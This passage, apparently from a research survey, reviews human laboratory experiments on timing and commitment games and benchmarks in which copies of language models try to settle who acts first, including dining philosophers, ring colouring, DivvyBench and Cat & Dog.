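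If a copy at the message log suspects that the other is holding out, it has more reason to post, because posting is less likely to cause a collision. Copies that lose confidence in the best shared policy therefore move back toward the symmetric equilibrium, which takes them longer but doesn't leave them waiting forever.

Oesterheld's ε program depends only on what the other program does, so a small difference in code doesn't matter if the behavior is the same. Races to commit may be most dangerous for near copies, because two instances of one model with different prompts could be similar enough to commit at the same moment but still commit to incompatible demands.

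## Laboratory experiments in which people choose when to move

The copies considered so far always act on the conclusions of their reasoning, but people often don't. Economists have paid students to play timing games in laboratories to see how closely they follow the theory. Some experiments use the two-period models, where waiting is free, and others charge players for every second they wait.

### Leaders who don't get their way

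In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) ran the action commitment game with 70 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student played a firm deciding how much to produce, and could either commit to a quantity in period 1 or wait. The computer matched the players with new random partners each round and showed them both firms' choices and profits afterwards.

If the leader produced 12 units and the follower made its best reply of 6, the leader earned 72 and the follower 36. If both firms produced 8, each earned 64. Leading was the best role and following the worst, as is usual when firms choose quantities. Hamilton and Slutsky's theory favors the outcome in which one firm commits to 12 and the other waits and then produces 6.

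Thirty of the students played 30 rounds with 13 possible quantities. Only 24 of 445 pairings (5%) ended in the predicted outcome. In 207 pairings the players moved one after the other, but the leader rarely took full advantage of moving first. About 10% of early commitments were to 12 units, while 8 and 10 units each made up about a quarter. Followers often answered a large quantity by producing more than their best reply, which reduced both firms' profits. Committing to 12 therefore earned a player 33 on average, compared with 59 for committing to 8 and 54 for waiting.

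The other 40 students played ten rounds of a simpler version with only three quantities, 6, 8 and 12. The predicted outcome again occurred in 5% of pairings, so the size of the first game doesn't explain why that outcome was rare. In 45% of pairings both firms produced 8, whether they moved together or in sequence. In 27 pairings a leader committed to 12 while the other firm waited, but the follower produced 6 in only ten of them. Producing 8 instead reduced the follower's profit by 4 and the leader's by 24.

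Huck and colleagues offer two reasons why players avoided the unequal outcome. First, the two equilibria differ only in who leads, so players have no way to choose between them. About a quarter of the encounters in the larger game showed signs of failed coordination. Second, people dislike earning half as much as their partner. This dislike probably matters even when coordination is easy, because players still avoided the unequal outcome in the simpler game, where coordination failures were rare.

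### Waiting when the theory says to hurry

Fonseca and colleagues tried to remove both obstacles by using the observable delay game with the same payoffs. In theory, both players should then announce period 1 and earn equal profits. They recruited 70 students in London to play 30 rounds. Fifty had a new random partner each round, and 20 kept the same partner throughout.

Nobody should wait in this game, but students with changing partners still did so more than a quarter of the time after 20 rounds of practice. They chose the early period 57% of the time in the first ten rounds, 69% in the next ten and 72% in the last ten. With a fixed partner, the share stayed close to half.

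The rules made surprisingly little difference. In Huck and colleagues' larger game, where one firm was supposed to wait, the corresponding shares of early choices were 56%, 65% and 62%.

Part of the explanation is that the students' earnings from leading, following or moving together differed from those in the theory. With changing partners, a leader in the last ten rounds earned 48.7 on average and a follower 46.3, because leaders produced less than predicted and followers more. Players who moved together earned about 56 each, whichever period they chose. The best choice was therefore to match the partner's timing, so a player who expected the partner to wait had good reason to wait too.

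Some students may also have liked waiting. Several wrote in a questionnaire that they chose period 2 to react to the other firm's output. Fonseca and colleagues connect this to a 2003 study by Tykocinski and Ruffle, who found that people often put off a decision even when waiting gives them no new information. With changing partners, early movers earned more on average than late movers throughout the experiment, although the difference was not statistically significant.

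Fixed partners seem to have used timing as a signal. In the last ten rounds, both firms waited in 26% of cases. They earned 61.9 each when both waited, compared with 41.0 when both moved early. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that by waiting, a player could show that it didn't plan to exploit the other as a leader, which made it easier for the two to restrict output together.

### When following pays best

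*Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* tested the action commitment game with pairs of firms that choose prices, one with low costs and one with high costs. In theory, the low-cost firm earns 196 by following, 181 by leading and 176 if both move at once. The high-cost firm earns 100, 97 and 96 in the same three cases. Both firms' payoffs are in the same order as in the running example.

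Sixty students played 30 rounds with changing partners, and another 12 played in six fixed pairs. With changing partners, low-cost players set their price early 30% of the time and high-cost players 16% of the time. Both players waited in 61% of pairings.

After a round in which both players had waited, low-cost players waited again 82% of the time and high-cost players 92%. They had little reason to stop, since low-cost players earned 175 on average when they set a price early and 180 when both waited. Most early prices were too close to the simultaneous price to bring the gains expected from moving first. The paper suggests that players may also have waited to reduce their uncertainty about the other firm.

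| Experiment | Both early | One leads, one follows | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues, 13 quantities | 38% | 47% | 16% |
| Huck and colleagues, 3 quantities | 11% | 47% | 43% |
| Fonseca and colleagues, changing partners, last ten rounds | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Fonseca and colleagues, fixed partners, last ten rounds | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs*, changing partners | 6% | 33% | 61% |
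| *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs*, fixed partners | 8% | 49% | 43% |

When partners changed every round, players could not agree on who would lead, so they moved in sequence only when they happened to choose different times. In the game with 13 quantities, players chose to move early 61% of the time. Two independent choices at that rate would differ 48% of the time, almost exactly as often as players moved in sequence.

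There is only weak evidence that fixed partners learned who should lead, which could have helped them do better than chance. In the price experiment, low-cost players in fixed pairs moved early 52% of the time and high-cost players 13% of the time. If they had chosen independently at those rates, about 51% of rounds would have had a leader and a follower, compared with the 49% that did. With only six pairs, one or two unusual ones could easily have changed the result. When there was a leader and a follower, the low-cost player usually led, as theory predicts.

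### Paying to hold out

Waiting was free in all of these games, and they always ended with period 2. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) studied people who had to pay for every second they waited. Two students competed for a prize worth 100 points, and both paid until one gave up and the other took the prize. Each knew their own cost per second but only the range of the other's, such as 2.2 to 4.4 points. Across the different versions of the experiment, 282 students took part, and most played 24 rounds.

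In the symmetric equilibrium, a player's cost determines how long they wait before giving up. When costs range from 2.2 to 4.4, a player with a cost of 4.4 should leave at once, one with a cost of 3.3 should wait about 18 seconds, and one with a cost of 2.5 should wait about 65 seconds.

When people watched a running clock and could leave at any moment, they held out for about 18% less time than the equilibrium predicts. A pair's combined spending was about 21% below the prediction. Practice didn't bring people closer to the equilibrium, and keeping the same partner for six rounds instead of changing partners every round made no clear difference.

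In another version, each player wrote down a limit in advance and the computer settled the contest immediately. The shortfall in how long players held out was then only about 8%, too small to distinguish from chance. Risk aversion should make players hold out for less time, but it doesn't alone explain why the clock mattered, because the two versions are strategically the same. Hörisch and Kirchkamp write that they don't know the reason.

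*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) found almost no overall deviation from equilibrium. In the experiment, 190 students played firms in a market too small for two. Each firm took in 100 points per second while sharing the market and 400 if the other left. In one version, staying in the market cost each player a private amount per second, drawn from a range of 95 to 405 in some sessions and 40 to 460 in others. In another version, players could instead earn that amount by leaving. Partners changed every round, and each round had a 1% chance per second of ending.

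In the last ten of the 20 rounds, the median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. The player with the higher cost left first in 76% of pairs and the one with the lower cost in 18%. In the remaining 6%, the round ended before either left. As the theory predicts, players left sooner when costs came from the wider range, because the other firm was then more likely to be profitable enough never to leave. Describing the cost as money lost or as income passed up made no significant difference.

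The two experiments differ in their equilibria, which may matter. Oprea and colleagues explain that a small chance of meeting a rival who will never leave reduces the symmetric equilibria to one. In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's contest, every player is certain to lose money by waiting, so there are many equilibria, including some in which one player gives up early. However, players who change partners every round would find it hard to settle who should give up early, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp saw the same early exits with changing partners.

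### Waiting for a volunteer

In an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004), groups of three waited for someone to provide a service that would benefit all of them. Because the players knew each other's costs, theory predicted that one particular player would volunteer immediately. According to Oprea and colleagues, that player was the volunteer only 41% of the time. Hörisch and Kirchkamp report that the groups also waited substantially longer than predicted.

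This casts doubt on the argument that a small known difference, such as a worse fallback, will make one player give way immediately. Students apparently can't rely on one another to reason backward from the end of the game, even when they can all see the difference.

Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, model a group of identical members who all know the payoffs. The volunteer gets less than the others, and everyone's payoff falls as time passes, as it does when copies wait for one of them to run a test. The game has both symmetric and asymmetric equilibria, so the payoffs don't determine who volunteers. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (2023), most pairs with equal costs solved this problem by taking turns, although they were choosing whether to volunteer, not when.

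Matching pennies gives players an even stronger reason to wait. Kováč and Schmidt report that they tested a continuous-time version of the game in the laboratory and let the players determine the order of moves. They used a "freeze time" method, which stops the clock after a move so that the other player can respond before any game time passes. People with ordinary reaction times can then make the instant responses in their theory. The experiment confirmed some of the theory's predictions.

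### Strangers and copies

Much of the separation into leaders and followers came from differences between the students. Among the 30 who played the larger game in Berlin, five almost always committed early and three almost always waited. If one of the five met one of the three, they would nearly always move in sequence without needing a coin flip. Two copies of either kind of player would nearly always make the same choice.

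Replacing strangers with copies makes it less likely that the two players move in sequence, if people differ in how often they move early. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of moving early, and the average chance across the group is q. Two random members choose different periods with probability 2q(1 − q). If each person instead plays against a copy that has the same chance but makes a separate random draw, this probability falls by twice the variance of the chances across the group. For example, if half the people always move early and half always wait, random pairs move in sequence half the time, while pairs of copies never do.

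People also differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) model the Berlin experiment with players who differ in this way and who each assume that the others take fewer steps. With a realistic average number of steps, the model rules out the predicted leader-follower outcome and produces delay. Fonseca and colleagues note that dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain delay in this game. If the players also make mistakes, the model can account for the most important features of the data. Two copies would take the same number of steps, so each would be wrong to assume that the other had taken fewer.

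In the contests with private costs, players drew different costs at random. They could all follow the same rule without randomizing, because under it the player with the higher cost would leave first. Copies with equal costs would leave at the same moment. In the data from Oprea and colleagues, the player with the higher cost almost always left first when the two costs were far apart, but did so much less reliably as the gap narrowed, which suggests that the rule depends on a clear difference.

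None of the participants were told that their partner would reason exactly as they did. Fonseca and colleagues told students with changing partners only that the computer would match them with a random participant each round, so each student had good reason to treat the partner's choice as separate from their own. The best shared policy for copies assumes that the two choices are linked, and these results can't show whether players who believed that would move sooner.

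The preference for waiting could still matter for language models if they pick up something like it from human writing. The habit would be worse for copies than for strangers, because copies would all share it. In the simpler Berlin game, nine of the 40 students waited in at least nine of their ten rounds. Two copies that each independently waited 90% of the time would both wait in 81% of rounds. One would move first while the other waited in only 18% of rounds, compared with 47% among the actual pairs of students.

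## Experiments in which language model agents can act or wait

Experimenters can easily pair a language model with an exact copy of itself, which they can't do with a student. In the benchmark DPBench, Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran five instances of one model as the dining philosophers, who each need two shared forks to eat. At every step, an instance can pick up its left fork, pick up its right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the two forks beside it are free. A philosopher who gets both forks eats, puts them down automatically and is immediately hungry again.

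An episode lasts up to 30 steps but ends early if the philosophers deadlock, which the benchmark defines as each holding exactly one fork. Each condition has 20 or 30 episodes. Under the standard prompt, all five share the goals of avoiding deadlock, eating as many meals as possible as a group and dividing them fairly. No philosopher earns more by going second, so DPBench tests whether copies can act differently when their goals don't conflict.

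In one version all the philosophers choose at the same time. In another they take turns, and each sees the result of the earlier moves. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Episodes | Deadlock when all choose at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
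| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random actions | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When all agents chose at the same time, four of the five models clearly deadlocked more often than agents acting at random. GPT-5.2 may not have. It deadlocked in five of 20 episodes and the random agents in four of 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-5.2 deadlocked less often than Grok, Llama and Gemini, but its lead over Claude is uncertain. The order of Claude, Grok and Llama could also be due to chance.

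Random agents do well on this measure because they rarely all reach in the same direction. But as a group they ate only 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes with three philosophers. Hasan and BusiReddyGari later dropped that condition from their main results because random play with three philosophers also deadlocks about 60% of the time. But a transcript from one of these episodes shows how the copies deadlock. At step 4, all three copies see two free forks, and each decides to take its right fork first because it reasons that a consistent order would help.

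"Right fork first" is close to the correct solution, since a fixed order on the forks prevents deadlock. But the right fork is a different fork from each seat, so all three instances pick up one fork and wait forever for a neighbor's. The temperature was 0.7, so the instances could have chosen differently. One worded its reasoning differently but still took the right fork.

### Grabbing together and waiting too much

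Taking turns solved the deadlock problem for Llama and Gemini. Claude still deadlocked in 60% of episodes when its instances acted one at a time, so simultaneous choice was not its only problem. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to waiting by default, which they also see in Grok. About 36% of Claude's actions in the deadlocked episodes were waits.

Waiting alone can't cause a deadlock, because a deadlock requires every philosopher to have picked up a fork. But waiting can contribute to one when a philosopher holds one fork and the other is free. If the philosopher waits instead of taking the second fork and eating, a neighbor may take that fork, which brings the group one step closer to deadlock.

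At other times, waiting is the right choice. If four philosophers have each taken their left fork, the fifth can prevent a deadlock by waiting instead of taking its own. One of its neighbors can then take that last fork and eat.

A designer therefore needs to know which failure is happening before choosing a remedy. Telling instances to hold back should help when they all grab at once, but it would probably make things worse when they already hesitate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari expect that a prompt that discourages waiting would reduce Claude's deadlocks, but they didn't test this.

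The deadlock rate also leaves out the failure most like two copies waiting at an empty message log. If all five philosophers waited for 30 steps with empty hands, the benchmark would record an episode with no meals and no deadlock. When the philosophers took turns, Gemini never deadlocked, but its groups ate fewer than two meals per episode on average, about half as many as GPT-5.2's. Unnecessary waiting could explain the low count, but so could other wasted moves.

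### What stopped the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all the philosophers choosing at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (74–97) | 0.146 |
| Prompt with the rules but no goal | 100% (84–100) | 0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% (70–97) | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70–95) | 0.141 |
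| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% (1–24) | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbors | 5% (1–24) | 0.585 |
| Prompt to vary the timing | 0% (0–16) | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a fixed order | 0% (0–16) | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% (4–26) | 1.111 |

The large gap between one round of messages and three may reflect when the instances talk as well as how much. In the one-round version, an instance sends its message together with its action, so its neighbors read the plan only after the sender has carried it out. In the three-round version, the instances finish talking before anyone acts, so they can read each other's plans, notice a clash and change course. Talking before acting is probably what helps, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of talking more.

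No model clearly benefited from a single round of messages. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%, though with 20 episodes per condition the true increase could be much smaller. Its instances did what they had announced only 29% of the time.

In the prompt about predicting neighbors, Hasan and BusiReddyGari told each instance to choose an action that would avoid conflict even if its neighbors reasoned in a similar way, and suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab. This is much like the reasoning available to copies that expect to choose alike. The prompt cut deadlock to 5%. But copies that applied the advice identically would all wait, so the result also depended on some difference between them, such as their separate random draws.

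The fixed order produced more meals than any other change at a five-seat table. Even-numbered philosophers took their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left, and every episode ended with 22 meals. But the philosophers shared the meals less evenly. On a fairness scale where 1 means equal shares, the fixed order scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages.

Varied timing prevented deadlock just as well, but groups ate only about eight meals per episode. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the low figure to philosopher 0, but this doesn't match their prompt, which gave all five philosophers the same advice to wait a turn or two sometimes, especially early in the episode, and to act after a long wait. A simpler explanation is that all five spent many turns doing nothing. The prompt also included no source of random numbers, so the philosophers may often have waited at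 the same time.

Doubling the number of philosophers, with no new instructions, reduced the deadlock rate from 90% to 10% for Gemini and from 77% to 17% for Llama. One philosopher who acts differently is enough to prevent deadlock, and a larger table is more likely to include one. As a rough illustration, suppose that at each step, each philosopher independently has a 60% chance of making the choice that causes deadlock if everyone makes it. Five philosophers would all make it in about 8% of steps, and ten in about 0.6%. Over 30 steps, the deadlock rates would be 91% and 17%.

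In real episodes, each step depends on the ones before, so this calculation shows only that a moderate tendency to act alike could produce such a large gap. Each of Gemini's philosophers ate almost four times as often at the larger table, so smaller jams weren't simply going uncounted there. A pair of copies doesn't have the protection of a larger group.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the larger table only on Gemini and Llama, and the new prompts and longer discussions only on Gemini. Neither model deadlocked when its instances took turns. It is an open question whether these remedies would help a model that tends to wait, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

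### Learning from going around in circles

Remembering earlier steps made no detectable difference to the philosophers, but in LoopBench, instances used their memories to work out new strategies. Parsaee and colleagues arranged 3, 5 or 11 instances in a ring. At each of 15 steps, every instance chose one of two colors, trying to differ from both neighbors. Because the number of instances was odd, the best possible result was one pair of matching neighbors.

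If all the instances start with the same color and all switch, they all match again, and this can go on forever. Keeping the same color is the equivalent of waiting. Each instance could see its own and its neighbors' past colors and write private notes to itself for the next step.

Instances of OpenAI's o3 typically began with a note to avoid their neighbors' colors. After switching back and forth, some wrote that an instance in conflict should wait one turn to see whether its neighbors resolved the conflict. In one run with a ring of five instances, three were holding their colors by step 3 while the other two kept switching. At step 4, the ring had only one conflict.

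Holding worked because only some of the instances did it. If all five had started holding while they showed the same color, they would have been stuck for as long as they kept to the rule.

Parsaee and colleagues scored each group from 0 to 100. A group scored 0 if it stayed as bad as it was at the start and 100 if it had only one clash throughout. They ran each setting five times.

| | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
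|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Rule that updates with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Random colors | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

A simple rule with a 30% chance of updating at each step did better than o3 on every ring, though only slightly on the smallest. On a ring of three, either all the colors match or there is exactly one clash. o3's score of 72.5 therefore means its instances all showed the same color for about four of the 15 steps. Choosing colors by coin toss should do about as well, since three coins all match a quarter of the time.

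o3 was better at stopping once it had found a good arrangement. The number of clashes rose in about 1% of its steps or fewer, compared with 7% to 11% under the 30% rule. GPT-4.1 Nano matched o3 on this measure in the smallest ring, but a group stuck in the worst possible state also scores well, because its clashes can't increase.

Instances may not have to discover a strategy themselves. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had always failed on the ring of three, but it succeeded in two of three trials when Parsaee and colleagues gave it the notes from a successful o3 run. In a few trials on the same ring, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reduced the number of clashes to one without such notes.

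### Newer models that have to judge when to move

Newer models have replaced all of those tested in DPBench and LoopBench. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) tested some more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a version of the card game The Mind. Two players each hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and can't see each other's. Together they have to play all the cards in ascending order, without communicating or taking turns. In the main text version, the model had to choose after each simulated second whether to play its lowest card or wait.

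Copies should have an advantage in this game because they are likely to keep the same pace. If both players wait in proportion to the gap between their own lowest card and the last card played, and both keep the same pace, the player with the lower card always moves first.

The longer one player waits, the more likely its lowest card is high, so the other becomes more confident about playing. Two copies of a model facing an empty message log have no hidden cards, and in the symmetric equilibrium they learn nothing new from a long silence.

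The larger models' behavior mostly fitted a strategy that treats silence as evidence. Some matched or beat the accuracy of the 150 people in the experiment and finished faster, although the models' time was simulated. Yang and colleagues mainly paired the players with scripted partners. They also paired models with themselves, but their text gives no separate results for those pairs.

People adapted to a partner better than GPT-6 Astra did. With a partner that always waited in proportion to the gap and adjusted its pace, people cut their error rate from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last. Astra started with fewer errors, but its rate barely changed, from 9.5% to 9.4%. With a partner that treated silence as evidence, Astra's rate fell from 10.0% to 7.2%.

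Yang and colleagues also asked for a decision every half or quarter of a second instead of every second, and many models then waited for a different length of time. They seemed to respond partly to how often they had been asked, though larger models were more consistent. GPT-6 Astra played only the one-second version. If agents watching a message log behave the same way, two copies that check it at different intervals may stop waiting at different times, even with the same instructions. A designer could use this to keep them from posting at the same time.

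### When the one who holds out gets more

In all of these experiments, the players share a goal. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) comes closer to the conflict in the running example. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, played a war of attrition in which they could exchange messages. At each step, a copy could continue or surrender. If only one surrendered, the other won a prize worth 5. Each step reduced both copies' payoffs, by 2 for the first step and half as much for each step after that. If neither had surrendered after 30 steps, both lost.

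The untrained copies often surrendered together, especially near the end. After Huh and Mohapatra fine-tuned the model, joint surrenders disappeared and more contests ended with only one copy surrendering. Two copies with the same weights can therefore learn to take different roles, at least when they can talk to each other.

The late surrenders are weaker evidence of a stand-off than they appear. The software treated any reply it couldn't parse as a decision to continue, which increased the number of joint surrenders at the last step. The copies also had little reason to give way late in the contest, because their total loss was capped at 4 and after five steps they could lose at most another 0.125.

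Even with perfect play, both copies would sometimes still be holding out at the end. If the copies could surrender before paying anything, and a joint surrender won neither of them the prize, this would happen in about a quarter of contests in the symmetric equilibrium. Huh and Mohapatra also told the copies to aim for an equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't show what the copies would do if simply asked to earn as much as possible.

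Other studies include only part of the problem. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses a volunteer's dilemma in which a model gets nothing if it volunteers, gets $1 if only others volunteer, and loses $5 if nobody does. Everyone chooses at the same time, so no model can wait to see whether another volunteers. The agents in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) can reconsider their moves every second for a minute, but they play a prisoner's dilemma, and neither has to commit first because both can keep changing their moves.

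Only Huh and Mohapatra's contest appears to have tested the conflict over payoffs. No published experiment seems to have let copies of a current model choose between a smaller payoff for posting first and a larger one for waiting to read the other copy's post.

The running example would make a simple test, because the symmetric equilibrium predicts a posting rate of about 12% per round, while the best shared policy predicts about 33%.

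## Experiments on whether model instances can settle roles without talking

Two copies that can't exchange messages have to settle who leads by reasoning about each other or about the task. Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a set of tests, to find out when this works. In one test, two instances of a model have ten steps to clear eight colored balls from a table, and at each step both reach for a ball at the same time. In the must-differ version, an instance gets a ball only if it reaches for it alone. In the must-match version, both have to reach for the same ball.

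The main model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, run without extended reasoning. At temperature zero and with a plain prompt, the instances never cleared the table in the must-differ version, even when they were named Leader and Follower. Both reached for the most obvious ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

### Predicting a copy

A common remedy is to have each agent predict the other's next move and respond to it. The table compares this with a plain prompt and with Theory of Scene, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose. The temperature was 0.7, and each result covers 150 episodes.

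| Prompt | Must differ | Must match | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the other agent and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

The agents predicted each other's moves correctly about 90% of the time when they had to match, but only about 30% when they had to differ. Suppose one copy predicts that the other will take the red ball, so it reaches for the blue one. The other copy makes the same prediction and also reaches for blue, so both predictions are wrong and the copies fail to differ. Seeing the other's past moves didn't help. When the agents had to differ, accuracy was 34% on the first step and 31% afterwards.

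In that version, prediction still raised success from 41% to 73%, because a wrong prediction does no harm if the copies happen to choose different balls. But prediction made the copies worse at matching, because when several balls were equally obvious, each copy guessed separately which one the other would pick.

### Giving the label something to do

In Theory of Scene, each agent works out a division of labor from what both can see. It is prompted to judge whether the agents' work overlaps, and whether each object needs both agents, only one, or one after the other. The agent then puts the objects in a fixed order and takes the share that goes with its label. For example, the Leader might take the first half of the list and the Follower the second half. Across the three versions of the task, average success was 99.6% with this method, up from 71.1% with prediction.

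The method can't replace the label, as Yuan and colleagues showed by keeping the Theory of Scene prompt and changing only what the agents were called. These are the success rates when the agents had to differ:

| Names | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

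The copies succeeded in one of 150 episodes at temperature zero when they had no names. Angluin's theorem implies that identical deterministic programs can't take different roles, so small numerical differences between the runs may explain the one success.

The low figures at higher temperatures are more surprising, because the copies had separate random draws. If each had picked uniformly from the remaining balls, they would have cleared the table within ten steps about 98% of the time. They succeeded much less often because the model concentrated its probabilities on a few balls. A random number generator would have worked almost as well as a label here, but it would have been useless when the copies had to match.

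Even ideal random draws work less well when there are only as many options as agents. Two copies drawing at random fill two different roles at most half the time, and this limit falls quickly as the group grows. The formula in Yuan and colleagues' paper gives a limit of 3.8% for five copies and five roles.

A label helps only if it changes what each copy is likely to do. If the labels make one copy post 75% of the time and the other 25%, exactly one of them posts in 62.5% of cases. The copies are certain to differ only if there is no option that both might choose. Even with Theory of Scene, the agents' first choices overlapped somewhat, and they wasted about 15% of their steps in the version where they had to differ.

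Showing the copies the same options in a different order can also lead them to choose differently. When one agent saw the list of objects reversed, success with the plain prompt rose from 41% to 95% in the must-differ version but fell from 97% to zero in the must-match version. A designer can use this method if the copies only ever need to differ.

Three other small models also succeeded at least 96% of the time with Theory of Scene in every version. Results with the plain prompt varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, succeeded 93% of the time in the must-differ version.

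Neither role had a higher payoff in DivvyBench. But in the running example, "the Leader posts and the Follower waits" is an equilibrium, so it should hold even between selfish copies, as long as they interpret the labels the same way.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their method where interests partly conflict. In GovSim, five agents share a resource that regrows, and each tries to harvest as much as it can over the long run. When agents were told to predict what the others would do, they expected heavy harvesting and rushed to take their share first, so the resource lasted 32% of the game on average. With Theory of Scene it lasted 85%, mostly because the agents divided the sustainable harvest equally.

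### Told that the partner is a copy

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model coordinates better when it knows that its partner is a copy of itself. It used a game called Cat & Dog, in which two players share a score. The first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

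The first player can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the rules don't assign an animal to either signal. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between the players, which lets the second player see the animal and guarantees a score of 5. If the second player always guesses, using the light is better only if that player has more than a 75% chance of reading the signal correctly.

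GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time under the standard prompt, but only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance. In that case, it nearly always turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on carries no information, so the second player would guess right only half the time and the average score would be zero.

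Knowing about the copy seems to have hurt because it made a shared signal look more reliable than it was. Using the light is worth 10 if both copies have the same idea of what it naturally means, but GPT-5.2 had no stable idea of its meaning. Knowing about the copy also misled two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B. When the animal was a dog, the rate at which they removed the wall fell from more than 95% to around 50%.

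Gemini 3 Pro did better with its copies without being told about them. It consistently used "on" to mean cat, both as sender and as receiver, so two instances could understand each other. Copies can therefore benefit from expecting to think alike, but only if the model gives compatible answers in both roles. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee this, because the sender and receiver see different prompts and answer different questions.

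Programs can sometimes coordinate by following an obvious order. In another game, programs written separately by five different models scored an average of 9.5 out of 10 when playing together, mostly because they all matched options to cards in alphabetical order. In Cat & Dog, relying on order led to disagreement because some programs put "on" before "off", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1.

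### A tunnel, a bridge and five levers

Three other games in the study come closer to testing who goes first. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap places. The middle tile has room for only one, so if both try to enter it at once, neither moves. Each turn takes a point off the score, and the best pairs cross in six turns with a score of −5.

Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged a score of −5.6, and two of GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9. Only one of GPT-5.2's 50 episodes scored −20 or worse, the study's threshold for a failure. The copies of both models could break a tie, though GPT-5.2 took about four turns longer than necessary. Each agent knew which end it had started from, so the copies didn't have to rely on chance to break the tie.

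Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program for each player, then paired programs from separate runs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs crossed perfectly with the partner they were written for, but failed in two of three pairings across runs. Those pairings probably failed because the programs used different rules for who goes first. A label such as "left" settles the roles only if both copies attach the same rule to it. For example, one program's rule might be that the agent from the left yields, and the other's that the agent from the right yields. Both agents then wait forever if each program controls the agent that yields under its own rule, and both try to enter the middle tile forever if the programs swap sides.

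In Brittle Bridge, two agents on the same side have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. A collapse costs 1,000 points. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about −150 points, roughly what seven collapses in 50 episodes would produce. GPT-5.2 averaged −13, although 10% of its episodes still counted as failures.

The third game has five levers and ten rounds, and the players score a point whenever they pull the same lever. Each player sees the levers numbered differently, so "always pull lever 1" doesn't work. After a mismatch, each can see what the other pulled. If both switch to the other's lever or both stay put, they mismatch again, so exactly one has to switch.

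Tossing a fair coin after each mismatch to decide whether to switch would earn about 8.4 points. Two instances of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2, and two of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1. The copies could usually resolve a mismatch, but they took longer than they would have by tossing coins.

### A rule against roles that could be swapped

Hayler and colleagues tried to improve coordination by adding a rule to the agents' prompt against any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, or on a role assignment that would work just as well with the roles swapped.

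The rule worked very well in Cat & Dog, where both models then always removed the wall and scored 5. Before the rule was added, 53% of Grok's games and 9% of GPT-5.2's ended with a score of zero or less. But in a similar ten-round game, where players have time to learn each other's signals, the rule made both models play safe every round, which lowered Grok's average score from 96 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50.

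On the bridge, the rule stopped the collapses and raised Grok's average score from −150 to −16. But the share of episodes that counted as failures rose from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge.

Two copies at an empty message log could easily have the same problem. "A posts and B waits" works just as well with the names swapped, so the rule against arbitrary roles discourages both copies from choosing it. Unless they have a random way to decide, each may then conclude that waiting is the only safe option. Yuan and colleagues saw similar hesitation when they tried the rule on DivvyBench, where the success rate in the must-differ version was only 57%. The rule makes sense when there is a safe option that needs no roles, but at the log one copy has to post first.

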